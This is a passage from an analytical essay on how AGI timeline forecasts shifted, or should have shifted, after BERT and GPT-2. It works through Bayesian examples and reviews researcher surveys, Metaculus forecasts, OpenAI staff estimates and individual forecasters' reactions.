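P(E) is the probability the observer gave to such evidence before seeing it. Since P(E | near) cannot exceed 1, the forecast can grow by a factor of at most 1/P(E). Someone who had given results like BERT's and GPT-2's an 80% chance of appearing by the end of 2019 could raise a 12% forecast to at most 15%, while someone who had given them a 20% chance could raise it to at most 60%.

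### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, although the starting forecast is close to what the surveys of 2016 and 2018 implied. "Near" means that AGI arrives by 2036. The forecaster considers three hypotheses:

- Scaling suffices: larger versions of existing methods, with more data and computing, will lead to AGI.
- New ideas are needed: AGI requires major discoveries that nobody has yet made.
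- AGI is very distant: the obstacles are so great that even a run of discoveries would probably leave it many decades away.

She starts by giving each a probability, and estimates the chance of AGI by 2036 if it is true.

| Hypothesis | Probability | AGI by 2036 if true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling suffices | 10% | 50% | 5.0% |
| New ideas are needed | 50% | 12% | 6.0% |
| AGI is very distant | 40% | 3% | 1.2% |
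| Total | 100% | | 12.2% |

Next she estimates how probable the evidence was under each hypothesis, say 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The first figure means that, if scaling suffices, there was an even chance of seeing results this good by the end of 2019. She multiplies each figure by the hypothesis's prior (the probability she started with), divides each result by their total so that the new probabilities add up to 100%, and applies the same chances of AGI by 2036 as before.

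| Hypothesis | Prior × likelihood | New probability | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling suffices | 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.050 | 0.050 / 0.190 = 26.3% | × 50% = 13.2% |
| New ideas are needed | 0.50 × 0.2 = 0.100 | 0.100 / 0.190 = 52.6% | × 12% = 6.3% |
| AGI is very distant | 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.040 | 0.040 / 0.190 = 21.1% | × 3% = 0.6% |
| Total | 0.190 | 100% | 20.1% |

Her forecast rises from about 12% to 20%. Now suppose she thinks the evidence discriminates less, and answers 0.3, 0.25 and 0.2.

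| Hypothesis | Prior × likelihood | New probability | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling suffices | 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.030 | 0.030 / 0.235 = 12.8% | × 50% = 6.4% |
| New ideas are needed | 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.125 | 0.125 / 0.235 = 53.2% | × 12% = 6.4% |
| AGI is very distant | 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.080 | 0.080 / 0.235 = 34.0% | × 3% = 1.0% |
| Total | 0.235 | 100% | 13.8% |

With the second set of answers, the probability of AGI by 2036 rises only from 12% to about 14%. In both cases, probability shifts mainly from "very distant" to "scaling suffices", and the probability of the middle hypothesis barely changes. Even the stronger evidence, which is five times as likely under "scaling suffices" as under "very distant", does not double the forecast, because most of the original 12% came from worlds in which new ideas are needed, and many worlds in which scaling suffices still do not produce AGI by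 2036. The likelihood ratio for AGI by 2036 is about 1.8 with the first set of answers and 1.15 with the second.

To express the change in years, she needs chances for later dates too. Suppose the chance of AGI by 2060 is 85%, 55% and 20% under the three hypotheses, and the chance by 2080 is 95%, 75% and 35%. If she spreads the probability evenly between dates, her median year is about 2067 before she sees the evidence. The stronger evidence moves it to 2056, and the weaker evidence moves it to 2064.

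The likelihoods are hard to choose, and it is easy to get them wrong by leaving out half of the evidence. E has to include BERT's failures on reworded tests and GPT-2's miscounted objects as well as the record scores. A mix of broad gains and elementary errors is roughly what one would expect if new ideas are needed, so the full results distinguish that hypothesis from "scaling suffices" less clearly than the successes alone would.

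### Other starting points

Two forecasters who agree on every likelihood can still reach very different conclusions if their priors differ. The table repeats the calculation for a forecaster who starts with probabilities of 2%, 48% and 50% for the three hypotheses, and for one who starts with 30%, 45% and 25%.

| Prior for "scaling suffices" | Forecast before | After weaker evidence | After stronger evidence |
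|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 9% | 12% |
| 10% | 12% | 14% | 20% |
| 30% | 21% | 24% | 33% |

The stronger evidence raises the sceptic's forecast by about three percentage points and the enthusiast's by more than eleven. The sceptic's final forecast is still lower than the middle forecaster's initial one. A forecaster who changed their estimate only slightly after GPT-2 was therefore not necessarily being stubborn, though they would still need to justify a very low prior.

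The forecast also depends heavily on the 50% chance of AGI by 2036 if scaling suffices. Nobody in 2019 knew how large a model AGI would require, so someone could accept that scaling would eventually work and still expect the necessary model to be unaffordable for decades. With a 25% chance instead, the forecast starts at about 10%, and the stronger evidence raises it to 14%.

### Why the two models are not two independent observations

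If the likelihoods of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 apply to BERT alone, a forecaster might apply them again when GPT-2 appears four months later. Squaring them gives 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01, and her forecast rises from 12% to 31%.

This counts much of the evidence twice. The correct likelihood for the pair is

P(BERT and GPT-2 | H) = P(BERT | H) × P(GPT-2 | BERT, H)

where H is any one of the hypotheses. The last term is the probability of GPT-2's results for someone who already knows about BERT's. Both models built on GPT-1's approach. After BERT had shown how well it worked, another success with it was fairly likely whether or not it led to AGI. If the forecaster gives GPT-2's results probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 once she knows about BERT, her forecast rises from 20% to 22%. Taking the models in the opposite order would change how much credit each receives, but not the total.

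GPT-2 still added some evidence, and it was more informative than BERT about generality. BERT needed fine-tuning for each task, so its results showed only that one pretrained model could be adapted to many tasks. GPT-2 attempted its tasks zero-shot, and its four sizes showed how performance changed as the network grew. But BERT's evidence was firmer, because outsiders could examine the model within weeks and its scores were much better. A forecaster who weighs generality heavily might use the example's weaker likelihoods for BERT, which bring her to 14%, and then likelihoods of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 for GPT-2, which bring her to 17%.

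### Reactions in February 2019

The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, contributors to an online forum debated whether it should change anyone's timeline. One compared it with AlphaStar, a program from the AI company DeepMind that had just beaten professional players at the video game StarCraft II. This contributor saw little effect on the chance of AGI within a year, because neither system worked out the consequences of possible actions. Both had got surprisingly far with simpler tricks and a great deal of computing. But the contributor thought AGI might still come earlier overall, because a single new method for such reasoning, combined with the same amount of computing, might be enough.

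The two halves of that answer are consistent because a forecast is an average of the probabilities under each hypothesis, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. If AGI within a year was extremely unlikely even assuming that scaling suffices, greater confidence in scaling could not make it likely.

The argument about a single missing method also shows that the worked example was too simple in keeping the chance of AGI fixed at 12% if new ideas are needed. That hypothesis covers everything from one missing idea to ten. If GPT-2 suggested that fewer ideas were missing than people had thought, the 12% should rise as well. Raising it to 18% after the stronger evidence increases the forecast from 20% to 23%.

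Another contributor advised against trusting demonstrations, saying that systems never work as well when outsiders choose the inputs. Someone replied that OpenAI had also published a lot of unprompted text, and that nobody can improve a score on a standard test by picking good examples, provided the laboratory reports it honestly. Both points are sound, and the advice applied much more to the unicorn story than to the test scores.

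A commenter added that, because OpenAI had withheld the full model, its effect on a forecast depended on how good the forecaster guessed it was. In the example, a forecaster who thinks closer inspection is equally likely to leave her with the stronger or the weaker evidence should average the two results and use 17% for now. By November, when the full model was public, she no longer had that reason to average them.

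The most radical comment was that GPT-2 brought AGI closer partly because of what it implied about human thinking. If much of thinking consists of producing a plausible continuation of what came before, then a machine that continues text already does much of what people do when they think. This would justify a bigger change in timelines than any test score. But GPT-2's fluency could just as well mean that writing is the easy part of thinking, and its output alone was not enough to establish which was true. Evidence that people make similar mistakes when their attention lapses would support the commenter's view, while GPT-2's failure at counting tasks that any attentive child can do is evidence against it.

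### Large, small or no change

The case for a large change is that BERT and GPT-2 weakened the reason AGI had seemed so far away. For decades, each task in language processing had needed its own design, and the work people do involves thousands of tasks. If each one required a separate invention, AGI would take a very long time. BERT and GPT-2 suggested that one method could cover many tasks, and GPT-2 improved with size and was still underfitting its training text. The remaining work would then be mostly buying chips, and companies can increase spending much faster than researchers can make discoveries. On this view, the idea that scaling suffices had looked fringe mainly because nobody had seen it work on anything as varied as language before these models.

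Someone arguing for a small change can accept most of those facts. ULMFiT, ELMo and GPT-1 had already shown the direction of progress, so by February 2019 much of the evidence was no longer new. The researchers surveyed in 2016 had expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, and GPT-2, which wrote pages that contradicted themselves, was not clearly ahead of that schedule. The evidence also came almost entirely from short English texts. Success on those texts made it somewhat more likely that the method would extend to planning, experiments and long projects, but in 2019 there was hardly any direct evidence that it would. A sensible forecaster would therefore have changed their probabilities by a few percentage points and waited for larger models.

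There are two arguments for leaving timelines unchanged. The first is that someone who followed the research closely might have shortened their timelines in the summer of 2018, before other people did, and found only what they expected in BERT and GPT-2. The second is that the results were equally likely whether AGI was near or far. AI had already produced a series of striking successes, such as victory at chess in 1997, that did not lead to general intelligence. A method that exploits patterns in text will do well on tests made of text even if it cannot lead to AGI.

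Rapid growth in computing is also weaker evidence for a large change than it seems. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had used the 3.4-month doubling to argue that AGI could plausibly be near. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, a guest post for AI Impacts that he revised five days before GPT-2's announcement, pointed out that the same data can easily support the opposite conclusion. One argument for that conclusion is that observers already knew how much AI had improved since 2012. If that improvement took 300,000 times as much computing, rather than the smaller increase they had assumed, then each doubling produced less progress than they had thought. Progress should therefore slow once spending can no longer grow at that pace. A forecaster has to decide whether computing will keep growing this fast or soon become too expensive.

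Each pair of positions parts on one assumption:

| Positions | Assumption in dispute |
|---|---|
| Large and small | Further gains in predicting text will bring the abilities that AGI needs outside language |
| Small and none | Broad success with language is likelier if AGI is near than if it is far |
| Large and none | The models' elementary errors reflect too little training, rather than something the method can never supply |

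The 2019 evidence bears most directly on the claim that scaling suffices. If that claim were true, size alone should improve performance across many tasks, as it did. If scaling were a dead end, performance could easily have levelled off at 300 million parameters. The likelihood ratio was therefore above 1, and only someone who had already expected the results could justify no change at all. There was little evidence about transfer beyond language, so the rise to 20% is hard to defend from that year's evidence alone. Results from four model sizes gave some reason to expect fewer errors as models grew, but could not show which errors would disappear.

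### What later progress can show

Evidence from later models has partly resolved the factual questions about the errors and the transfer beyond language. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, maintains a series of measurements that starts with GPT-2.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on most of 170 tasks and had AI models attempt the same ones. The simplest, which asks which of four files is a shell script (a list of commands for a computer), takes a person about three seconds. The longest take many hours. For each model they fitted the curve

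p(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where t is the time a task takes a person, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ converts any number into a probability. When t equals h, the probability is one half. The value of h is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time.

GPT-2's time horizon was two seconds. OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes, 3,300 times as long, which amounts to between 11 and 12 doublings in about six years. In the trend fitted to all the models, the horizon doubles about every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the series that November with tasks that take people far longer, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's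 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The direction of this trend is more certain than any particular value. The two-second estimate for GPT-2 comes from short single-step tasks that Kwa and colleagues wrote to measure models from before 2023. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, which lowered its time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

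Increasing the time horizon by the same factor can also take different amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the difficulty of 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

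Even after these corrections, the hypothesis that AGI is very distant has lost more probability than any other. If it were true, a single line of models would have been unlikely to go from tasks of a few seconds to tasks of nearly two hours by 2025. Kwa and colleagues attribute the progress mainly to greater reliability, better recovery from mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use. They looked at about 30 failed attempts by each of two models. A 2023 version of GPT-4 had repeated an unsuccessful action in 12 of them, and OpenAI's later model o1 in 2. GPT-2 had shown little sign of these abilities, and in 2019 one could reasonably have doubted that its successors would acquire them.

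How the gain divides between "scaling suffices" and "new ideas are needed" depends on what counts as a major new idea. Epoch AI, a research group, found that several measures of capability began to improve faster around the release of reasoning models in 2024. Developers train these models to work through a problem in writing before they answer. They use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever succeeded. Reinforcement learning was well known in 2019, and the computing it uses is another kind of scaling. If reasoning models count as scaling for those reasons, "scaling suffices" gained most. Someone who had taken "scaling" to mean only larger networks predicting the next word should assign part of the gain to "new ideas are needed".

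The series is also weaker evidence about progress in the rest of human work than its steepness suggests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do any eight-hour job, because the tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, have clear success criteria, and require no knowledge of a particular workplace. Results on other kinds of work are weaker. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations in the November study useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Within a year, however, the best models had improved at designing evaluations from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

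Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's time-horizon series with records of how AI performs on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's records and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The extrapolations convert scores on another index into METR's units, so the gap is not an error in METR's own measurements. But AGI must also do messy real-world work, and there is less evidence that scaling suffices for that.

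Even if that hypothesis turns out to be entirely right, this won't show that a large change was justified in 2019. In the worked example, one forecaster gave "scaling suffices" a probability of 26% after seeing BERT and GPT-2, and the other gave it 13%. If it proves true, the first forecaster's probability will have been twice as high, which is modest evidence that she judged the likelihoods better. But someone who had jumped to 90% after reading the unicorn story, without good reason, would score far better than either, because whoever was most confident of a single outcome always scores best when it happens.

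An observer in 2019 also had no time-horizon series to consult. GPT-2 is the first point in that series, but it was measured years later, and a single point can't show a trend. The observer had several impressive recent results and no way of knowing which would lead furthest. The forum contributor who expected AGI somewhat earlier had named AlphaStar alongside GPT-2, and anyone who made a large change to their timelines after every such success would have had to make one for AlphaStar too.

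## How surveyed researchers and forecasting crowds reacted

Most machine-learning researchers do not seem to have changed their timelines much in 2019, and many may not have changed them at all. The main evidence comes from a survey by Zhang and colleagues, who contacted all 2,652 people with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2018. Most respondents answered between 16 September and 13 October 2019, when BERT was almost a year old and OpenAI had released every size of GPT-2 except the largest. Some questionnaires lacked questions because of a technical error, so Zhang and colleagues sent out a corrected version in March 2020. Of the 524 people who responded, 296 gave usable forecasts.

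Zhang and colleagues also recontacted the 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey, and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers. Two surveys can differ simply because different people took part, so these 49 give a rare view of how the same people's forecasts changed.

### The date of human-level AI

Zhang and colleagues gave the 49 returning respondents the 2016 definition of HLMI, which covers every task. They gave new respondents a definition that is easier to meet, which requires that machines together can do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

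| | All respondents, 2016 | New respondents, 2019 | The 49 in 2016 | The 49 in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI by | 2032 | 2034 | 2037 | 2042 |
| 50% chance by | 2058 | 2060 | 2062 | 2076 |
| 90% chance by | 2106 | 2107 | 2105 | 2134 |
| Chance by 2035 | 14% | 11% | 8% | 4% |

The median year for HLMI moved two years later between the surveys, which could be chance, and the estimated probability of HLMI by 2035 fell slightly. The 2019 survey used an easier definition of HLMI, which should have made its dates earlier even if nobody had changed their mind. The change in definition therefore cannot explain why the dates did not get earlier.

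The 49 moved much further, from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people this too could be chance. Nearly all of the shift came from the 22 who were asked for the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Their median answer for 40 years fell from 22% to 10%. The other 27 were asked for the dates by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and their median date for 50% moved a few years earlier. When Zhang and colleagues tested the two forms of the question separately, only the probability answers had changed significantly. This is weak evidence that researchers became more sceptical, and it doesn't suggest that they had shortened their timelines.

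In the worked example of the forecaster with three hypotheses, the stronger evidence moved the median 11 years earlier and the weaker evidence moved it three years earlier. The survey could easily have missed a three-year shift, since changing the averaging method had moved the 2016 date by as much. An 11-year shift across the whole field would probably have been visible.

### Milestones that came closer

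For 13 of the 18 AI milestones in both surveys, researchers in 2019 gave an earlier date for a 50% chance of success than researchers in 2016 had. Each respondent forecast three milestones, such as folding laundry as well as a shop employee or writing a novel that reaches the *New York Times* bestseller list. The date for the bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034. Zhang and colleagues suggested that this might reflect progress with transformers, citing the BERT paper.

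Together with the unchanged date for HLMI, this suggests that researchers took in the news about language but did not connect it to AGI. Zhang and colleagues also found no significant correlation between when respondents expected HLMI and when they expected the milestones, which seems to support that reading. This result covered 782 milestone forecasts from 266 people.

The count of 13 milestones depends on how the answers were combined. Zhang and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, defined by two numbers, to each person's three answers, then took the median of each number. In 2016, the researchers had instead averaged everyone's probability for each year, which gives extreme answers more influence. With the 2016 method, only 7 of the 18 milestones moved earlier.

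| Milestone | Change in 50% date, 2019 method | Change in 50% date, 2016 method |
|---|---|---|
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 29.3 years earlier | 18.5 years earlier |
| Write a bestselling novel | 24.7 years earlier | 14.7 years earlier |
| Prove publishable theorems | 11.9 years earlier | 18.0 years earlier |
| Compose a Top 40 song | 7.7 years earlier | 0.1 years later |
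| Transcribe speech in a noisy place | 1.7 years earlier | 0.7 years later |
| Translate as well as an amateur fluent in both languages | 1.1 years later | 1.4 years later |
| Write a history essay that gets high grades | 1.6 years later | 0.3 years later |
| Handle telephone banking | 3.5 years later | 1.5 years later |

The forecast dates for writing a bestseller, competing in the Putnam contest and proving theorems moved more than a decade earlier by either method. The dates for translation, essay writing and telephone banking, which are much closer to what language models were doing in 2019, moved later.

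### Whether the language models were the cause

Changes in wording complicate the comparison. In 2016 respondents estimated when a milestone would be feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could reach it within a year if it chose to. In 2019 respondents estimated when someone would reach it and make the result public, which should come later. The essay milestone also became harder, changing from a high school essay to a ten-page essay for a college class. These changes may account for the slightly later forecasts for translation, essays and telephone banking. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that such changes cannot explain forecasts that moved earlier, as the one for the bestseller did.

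Another change could have made milestones look closer. Some respondents gave the probability of reaching a milestone within 10, 20 and 50 years in 2016, but within 1, 5 and 10 years in 2019. Ten years was therefore the shortest period in 2016 and the longest in 2019, and people may give a higher probability to the last period listed. For telephone banking, the average probability within ten years rose from 39% to 73%, but among respondents who gave dates instead, the median wait for a 50% chance grew from six years to eight.

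The bestseller result passes this check. Among people who gave dates, the median wait for a 50% chance of a bestseller halved, from 30 years to 15. But the same check shows even larger falls in mathematics, from 35 years to 12.5 for the Putnam contest and from 50 years to 20 for publishable theorems. Each of these medians comes from only 15 to 22 people, but the mathematics results still count against the language explanation, because GPT-2 could not reliably count trophies and nothing about either BERT or GPT-2 pointed to success in mathematics.

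The forecast date for beating professional testers at every Atari game, with no human demonstrations, also moved from 2033 to 2024. In March 2020, about half a year after most people had answered, DeepMind announced a system that beat the human benchmark on these games. By the more sensitive of two statistical tests, forecasts changed significantly for three milestones: the Putnam contest, Atari, and sorting pictures of unfamiliar objects into groups. The change for the bestseller milestone narrowly missed significance. By the other test, forecasts didn't change significantly for any of the 18 milestones.

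The people who answered both surveys give some reason to doubt that optimism about language rose generally. Those who gave dates put the milestones further away in 2019 than they had in 2016. Seven people forecast the history essay, and their combined date moved from 2025 to 2034. Ten forecast translation, and their combined date moved from 2023 to 2030. The groups are tiny, and the switch from "feasible" to "achieved" could explain part of the change, but people impressed by language models would be expected to move their dates earlier.

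The lack of correlation between forecasts for milestones and for HLMI is also ambiguous. People who are generally optimistic about technology should give early dates for both, even if they see no logical connection between writing a novel and AGI. The absence of even this pattern suggests that individual answers were very noisy. The form of the question also affected them, as people who gave dates for HLMI had much shorter timelines than people who gave probabilities. If the answers are that noisy, the lack of correlation is little evidence of how researchers reasoned, and a steady median is weaker evidence of their convictions than it seems.

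Many respondents may not have thought much about the two models. Zhang and colleagues chose authors from conferences that cover all of machine learning, not language specialists, and a third of the respondents were PhD students. Zhang and colleagues didn't ask them about BERT or GPT-2, or why their forecasts differed from those of 2016. The claim that the field absorbed the language results but failed to apply them to AGI rests mainly on one milestone about novels. The answers fit better with the view that researchers had grown more confident about machine learning, even on hard, distant tasks, but not about HLMI.

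### What forecasting crowds had been asked

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' probabilities for future events into running forecasts. Its two best-known AGI questions opened after GPT-2's announcement, so they do not record the immediate reaction, which a running forecast could in principle capture but a survey every three years could not. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) dates the first question, which uses a relatively undemanding standard, to 18 January 2020. A stricter question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, opened on 23 August 2020, after GPT-3.

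*Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016) asked forecasters in December 2016 whether machines would match human experts in a test of physics, mathematics and computer science. The question was still open when BERT and GPT-2 were released. The crowd's probability had reached 96% by November 2025, but that figure reflects everything that happened after the models' release.

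A second question limits how sharply the forecast could have jumped in 2018 and 2019. Tamay, in *Will AI progress surprise us by predictions of AGI jumping sharply?*, asked whether the odds of parity by 2040 would at least triple within any two months. Manifold Markets' *Will AI progress surprise Metaculus?* reproduces the rules, which require the odds to triple in both the ordinary community forecast and Metaculus's own weighted forecast. A rise from 60% to about 82% would triple the odds.

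Tamay's question was probably available within weeks of BERT's release and well before GPT-2's, because its number is lower than that of a question Metaculus (2018) opened on 5 November 2018. It was still open in autumn 2024, when forecasters gave an 80% chance that the odds would triple. Neither model therefore seems to have caused a recorded tripling.

Tripling the odds takes a likelihood ratio of 3. In the worked example, the stronger evidence had a ratio of only 1.8, so a crowd that reacted as strongly as that forecaster would not have met Tamay's condition. The question therefore rules out a dramatic reaction on Metaculus, but not a substantial one.

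### The "80 years" chart

A widely shared chart in *Big Ideas 2024* (2024), a report by the investment company ARK Invest, appears to show a much more dramatic history. It plots the expected number of years until a general AI system on an axis that begins in 2019. The labels fall from 80 years, described as the average before GPT-3, to 50, 34, 18 and finally 8. Salis, in *AGI forecasts drop from 80 years to under 10 years since 2019*, turned this into the plain statement that forecasters in 2019 put AGI about eighty years ahead. If that were true, BERT and GPT-2 would have had remarkably little effect on forecasters.

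ARK Invest took its data from Metaculus. The standard it describes requires a single system to pass a two-hour Turing test (convincing judges that it is human), do well on a test of knowledge and logic, and follow instructions to assemble a complex model car. This matches the stricter Metaculus question. That question opened in August 2020, three months after GPT-3 came out, so it has no forecasts from 2019.

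The line can start earlier because, according to a note beneath the chart, ARK Invest estimated part of it from forecasts for a weaker benchmark. If that was the "weakly general" question, as seems likely, the oldest real forecasts date from January 2020, four months before GPT-3 and almost a year after GPT-2's announcement. ARK would then have derived the 80-year figure from a few months of answers to a different question. The figure cannot show what forecasters believed in 2019, let alone how BERT or GPT-2 affected them.

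Other records from the period also make the figure look implausible. Eighty years from 2019 is 2099, and the researchers in Zhang and colleagues' survey gave HLMI more than an 80% chance of arriving before then. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) reported that Metaculus forecasters expected AGI between 2035 and 2040, which was 14 to 19 years away, while ARK Invest's line was at 34 years or more. Definitions differ between questions, but a gap of that size suggests that the conversion accounts for much of the early part of the line.

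The later fall is better documented. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the Metaculus median for the stricter question was 2040 at the end of October 2022. By late March 2023, shortly after GPT-4's release, the forecast had fallen by about seven years, to roughly 2033, according to *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023).

Even a well-recorded crowd is not a sample of informed opinion. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that Metaculus seems to attract people unusually interested in AI. In 2022, 33 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about political events, gave AGI a 25% chance by 2048, while the Metaculus crowd, using the same definition, gave it 50% by 2040. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* points out that a crowd's forecast can also change because different people have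 joined, without anyone changing their mind.

### When the surveyed medians moved

Researchers' median forecasts barely changed for three more years. *Timeline of AI timelines* lists another survey of machine-learning researchers, conducted between June and August 2022, with a 50% date of 2059. This was still within a year or two of the 2016 figure, two years after GPT-3.

The same team's next survey, in 2023, put a 50% chance of HLMI at 2047, 13 years earlier than its calculation for 2022, and a 10% chance at 2027. Between the two surveys, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a chatbot that people could use without technical knowledge, and then GPT-4.

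Some of this delay was reasonable, because GPT-4 could do far more than GPT-2 and so was much stronger evidence. But GPT-3 had already shown in 2020 that larger models could learn tasks from a few examples, and the 2022 median shows no sign of a response. This suggests that many researchers outside the language field reacted to systems they had used themselves rather than to published results. If so, the flat median of 2019 reflects how widely BERT and GPT-2 were known more than how researchers judged them.

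The 2023 respondents also repeated an old inconsistency. They gave a 50% chance of automating every occupation by 2116, which was earlier than the 2164 estimate from the year before but still 69 years after their date for machines outperforming people at every task. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* raises a similar doubt about the milestone forecasts. It calls the 2016 forecasts astonishingly accurate, including the expectation that AI would be writing high-school history essays by 2023, but finds that the 2022 survey undermines the impression of expertise. Zhang and colleagues counted only achievements that met the exact definitions and found that two milestones had happened by January 2022. The 2016 forecasts implied about four, a difference that could be due to chance.

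More recently, researchers have tried to distinguish changes in people's views from changes in who was surveyed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* presents the June 2026 results from the eighth round of a panel that began in summer 2025 and includes AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its organisers can repeat earlier questions and compare the answers. The nearest equivalent for the years around BERT and GPT-2 is Zhang and colleagues' group of 49, which was too small to show whether even its own members had changed their minds.

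## How individual forecasters and OpenAI staff reacted

Surveys and crowd forecasts provide estimates without reasons. A few people who followed AI closely recorded both, and OpenAI's staff recorded at least an estimate. What they said at the time deserves more trust than what they recalled years later, when language models were famous and people knew which early hunches had been right.

### The vote at OpenAI

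The best-known estimate from OpenAI's staff comes from *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020), a journalist's account of visiting the company. It reported that employees vote every year on when AGI will arrive. They mostly treat the vote as a fun way to bond, and their estimates differ widely, but half of them bet that AGI was likely within 15 years. The article appeared in February 2020, so that meant by about 2035. The researchers Zhang and colleagues had surveyed a few months earlier gave HLMI an 11% chance by that year.

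This striking contrast concerns the level of OpenAI's forecasts, not how they had changed. Finding out whether GPT-2 shortened timelines at OpenAI would also require the result of a vote held before February 2019. Even comparing two votes could mislead, because the people voting change. Suppose that 40 of a laboratory's 100 employees expect AGI within 15 years. If it then hires 50 more, of whom 35 expect the same, the share rises from 40% to 50%, though nobody has changed their mind.

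People who expected AGI soon also had more reason to join OpenAI. Hao's article, quoted in a forum discussion titled *The messy, secretive reality behind OpenAI's bid to save the world*, distinguishes two theories of how AGI will come about. One holds that all the necessary techniques exist and developers only have to scale and assemble them, the other that AGI needs an entirely new approach. Hao wrote that most researchers fall between the two, but that OpenAI had consistently been almost entirely at the "scale-and-assemble" end. According to The Next Web (2020), she also reported that OpenAI tied employees' pay to how well they adhered to its charter, the statement of its mission. OpenAI would therefore probably have had short timelines even without GPT-2.

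### What people said in 2019

John Schulman, who co-led OpenAI's work on reinforcement learning, had described the staff's forecasts more vaguely in a 2019 interview with the physicist Stephen Hsu. He said that OpenAI occasionally surveyed its employees, and that he didn't know the exact median but was pretty sure it was less than 50 years. He was responding to Hsu's remark that surveys of the field typically gave 50 to 100 years. A median of 15 years would also have fitted his answer, so his statement and Hao's figure don't show that the staff's forecasts fell from 50 years to 15.

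In the interview, Schulman said that GPT-2 had probably surprised everyone and that it "updated me a lot", although he did not work on language himself. It persuaded him that a network such as a transformer could learn almost any computation, given the right training data. He said it also reinforced OpenAI's existing love of scaling things up and changed the staff's view of which problems they could solve in the near future.

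Schulman did not turn any of this into an estimate in years, and he still saw gaps in what existing methods could do. Someone who leaves a glass on the edge of a table and later finds it broken can learn from that one event not to do it again. Schulman could not see how existing methods would allow a system to do the same, though he added that such problems often turn out to have simple solutions. In the terms of the worked example, GPT-2 had moved him towards "scaling suffices", but he still gave some weight to "new ideas are needed".

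Hsu's co-host, Corey Washington, was even more surprised. He had studied linguistics at MIT in the mid-1980s, when people there considered machine translation hopeless without linguists' help. Asked whether he would have bet against GPT-2's method before reading the paper, he said he would have answered "no way in hell". Washington had no inside knowledge of OpenAI, so the paper alone changed his mind about how language works. But he used GPT-2 mainly to criticise his old field and did not say that he now expected AGI sooner.

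Mitchell's reaction also shows that someone could be very impressed by GPT-2 as a language model without treating it as news about AGI. She compared the step from her 1990s title-writing program to GPT-2 with going from a dripping faucet to Niagara Falls, but she still thought headlines about an AI too dangerous to release were overwrought.

Some people treated it that way at once. In *Implications of GPT-2*, a LessWrong post, Gurkenglas (2019) thought that a future version might be decisive in making AI safe. If a model could continue a conversation so well that a judge took it for a person, people could have it imitate safety researchers and put many of these imitations to work together. Gurkenglas gave no date for this but said it would not be surprising.

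A sceptic in the replies offered a test instead. He was pretty sure that GPT-2 could not finish a sentence giving the sorted version of the list [3,1,2,2]. Another contributor answered that even the small public model wrote valid lists that were somewhat more sorted than not. The sceptic then realised that this was a poor test, since "2,3" probably occurs more often than "3,2" in ordinary text, and proposed asking for the median of five small random numbers. He predicted that GPT-2 would fail at least one time in five, and his critic accused him of moving the goalposts.

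The exchange is typical of written reactions from early 2019. People argued about what GPT-2 could do, often making claims that anyone could check within days, but rarely said what it meant for AGI timelines. A prediction about sorting numbers is easier to check than a median year for AGI. But without their probabilities for AGI from before and after GPT-2's release, we can't tell how much any of them changed their forecasts.

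### Irpan's two forecasts

Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher interested in robotics, made numerical AGI forecasts both before and after GPT-2's release. In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, Irpan (2020) compared his new forecast with one he had made five years earlier. He defined AGI as a system that matches or exceeds people at 95% or more of economically valuable work.

| Date of forecast | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
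|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2045 | 2050 | 2070 |
| August 2020 | 2035 | 2045 | 2070 |

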